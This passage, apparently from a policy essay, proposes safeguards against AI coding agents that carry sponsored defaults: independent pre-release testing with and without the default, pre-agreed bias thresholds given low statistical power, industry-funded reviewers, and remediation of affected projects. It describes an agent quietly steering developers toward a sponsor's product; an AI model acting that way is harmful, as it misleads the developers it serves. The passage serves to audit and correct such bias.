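If a maker wants to keep a sponsored default, an independent reviewer could approve it first, as prosecutors required for Practice Fusion's sponsored alerts. The reviewer would test the agent with and without the default before release, and again after each new model. The maker and the reviewer would have to agree in advance on the largest acceptable difference, because a small test can miss a real bias. With 42 runs with the default and 42 without, the reviewer would usually find no significant difference even if the sponsor had gained 5 points. A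 fund paid for by all the makers could cover the reviewer's costs, so the reviewer doesn't depend on the company under review.

None of these measures changes the projects that a biased agent has already built. If the maker kept records, it could tell developers which projects received the sponsor's product during the deal and offer to have the agent replace that product at the maker's expense.
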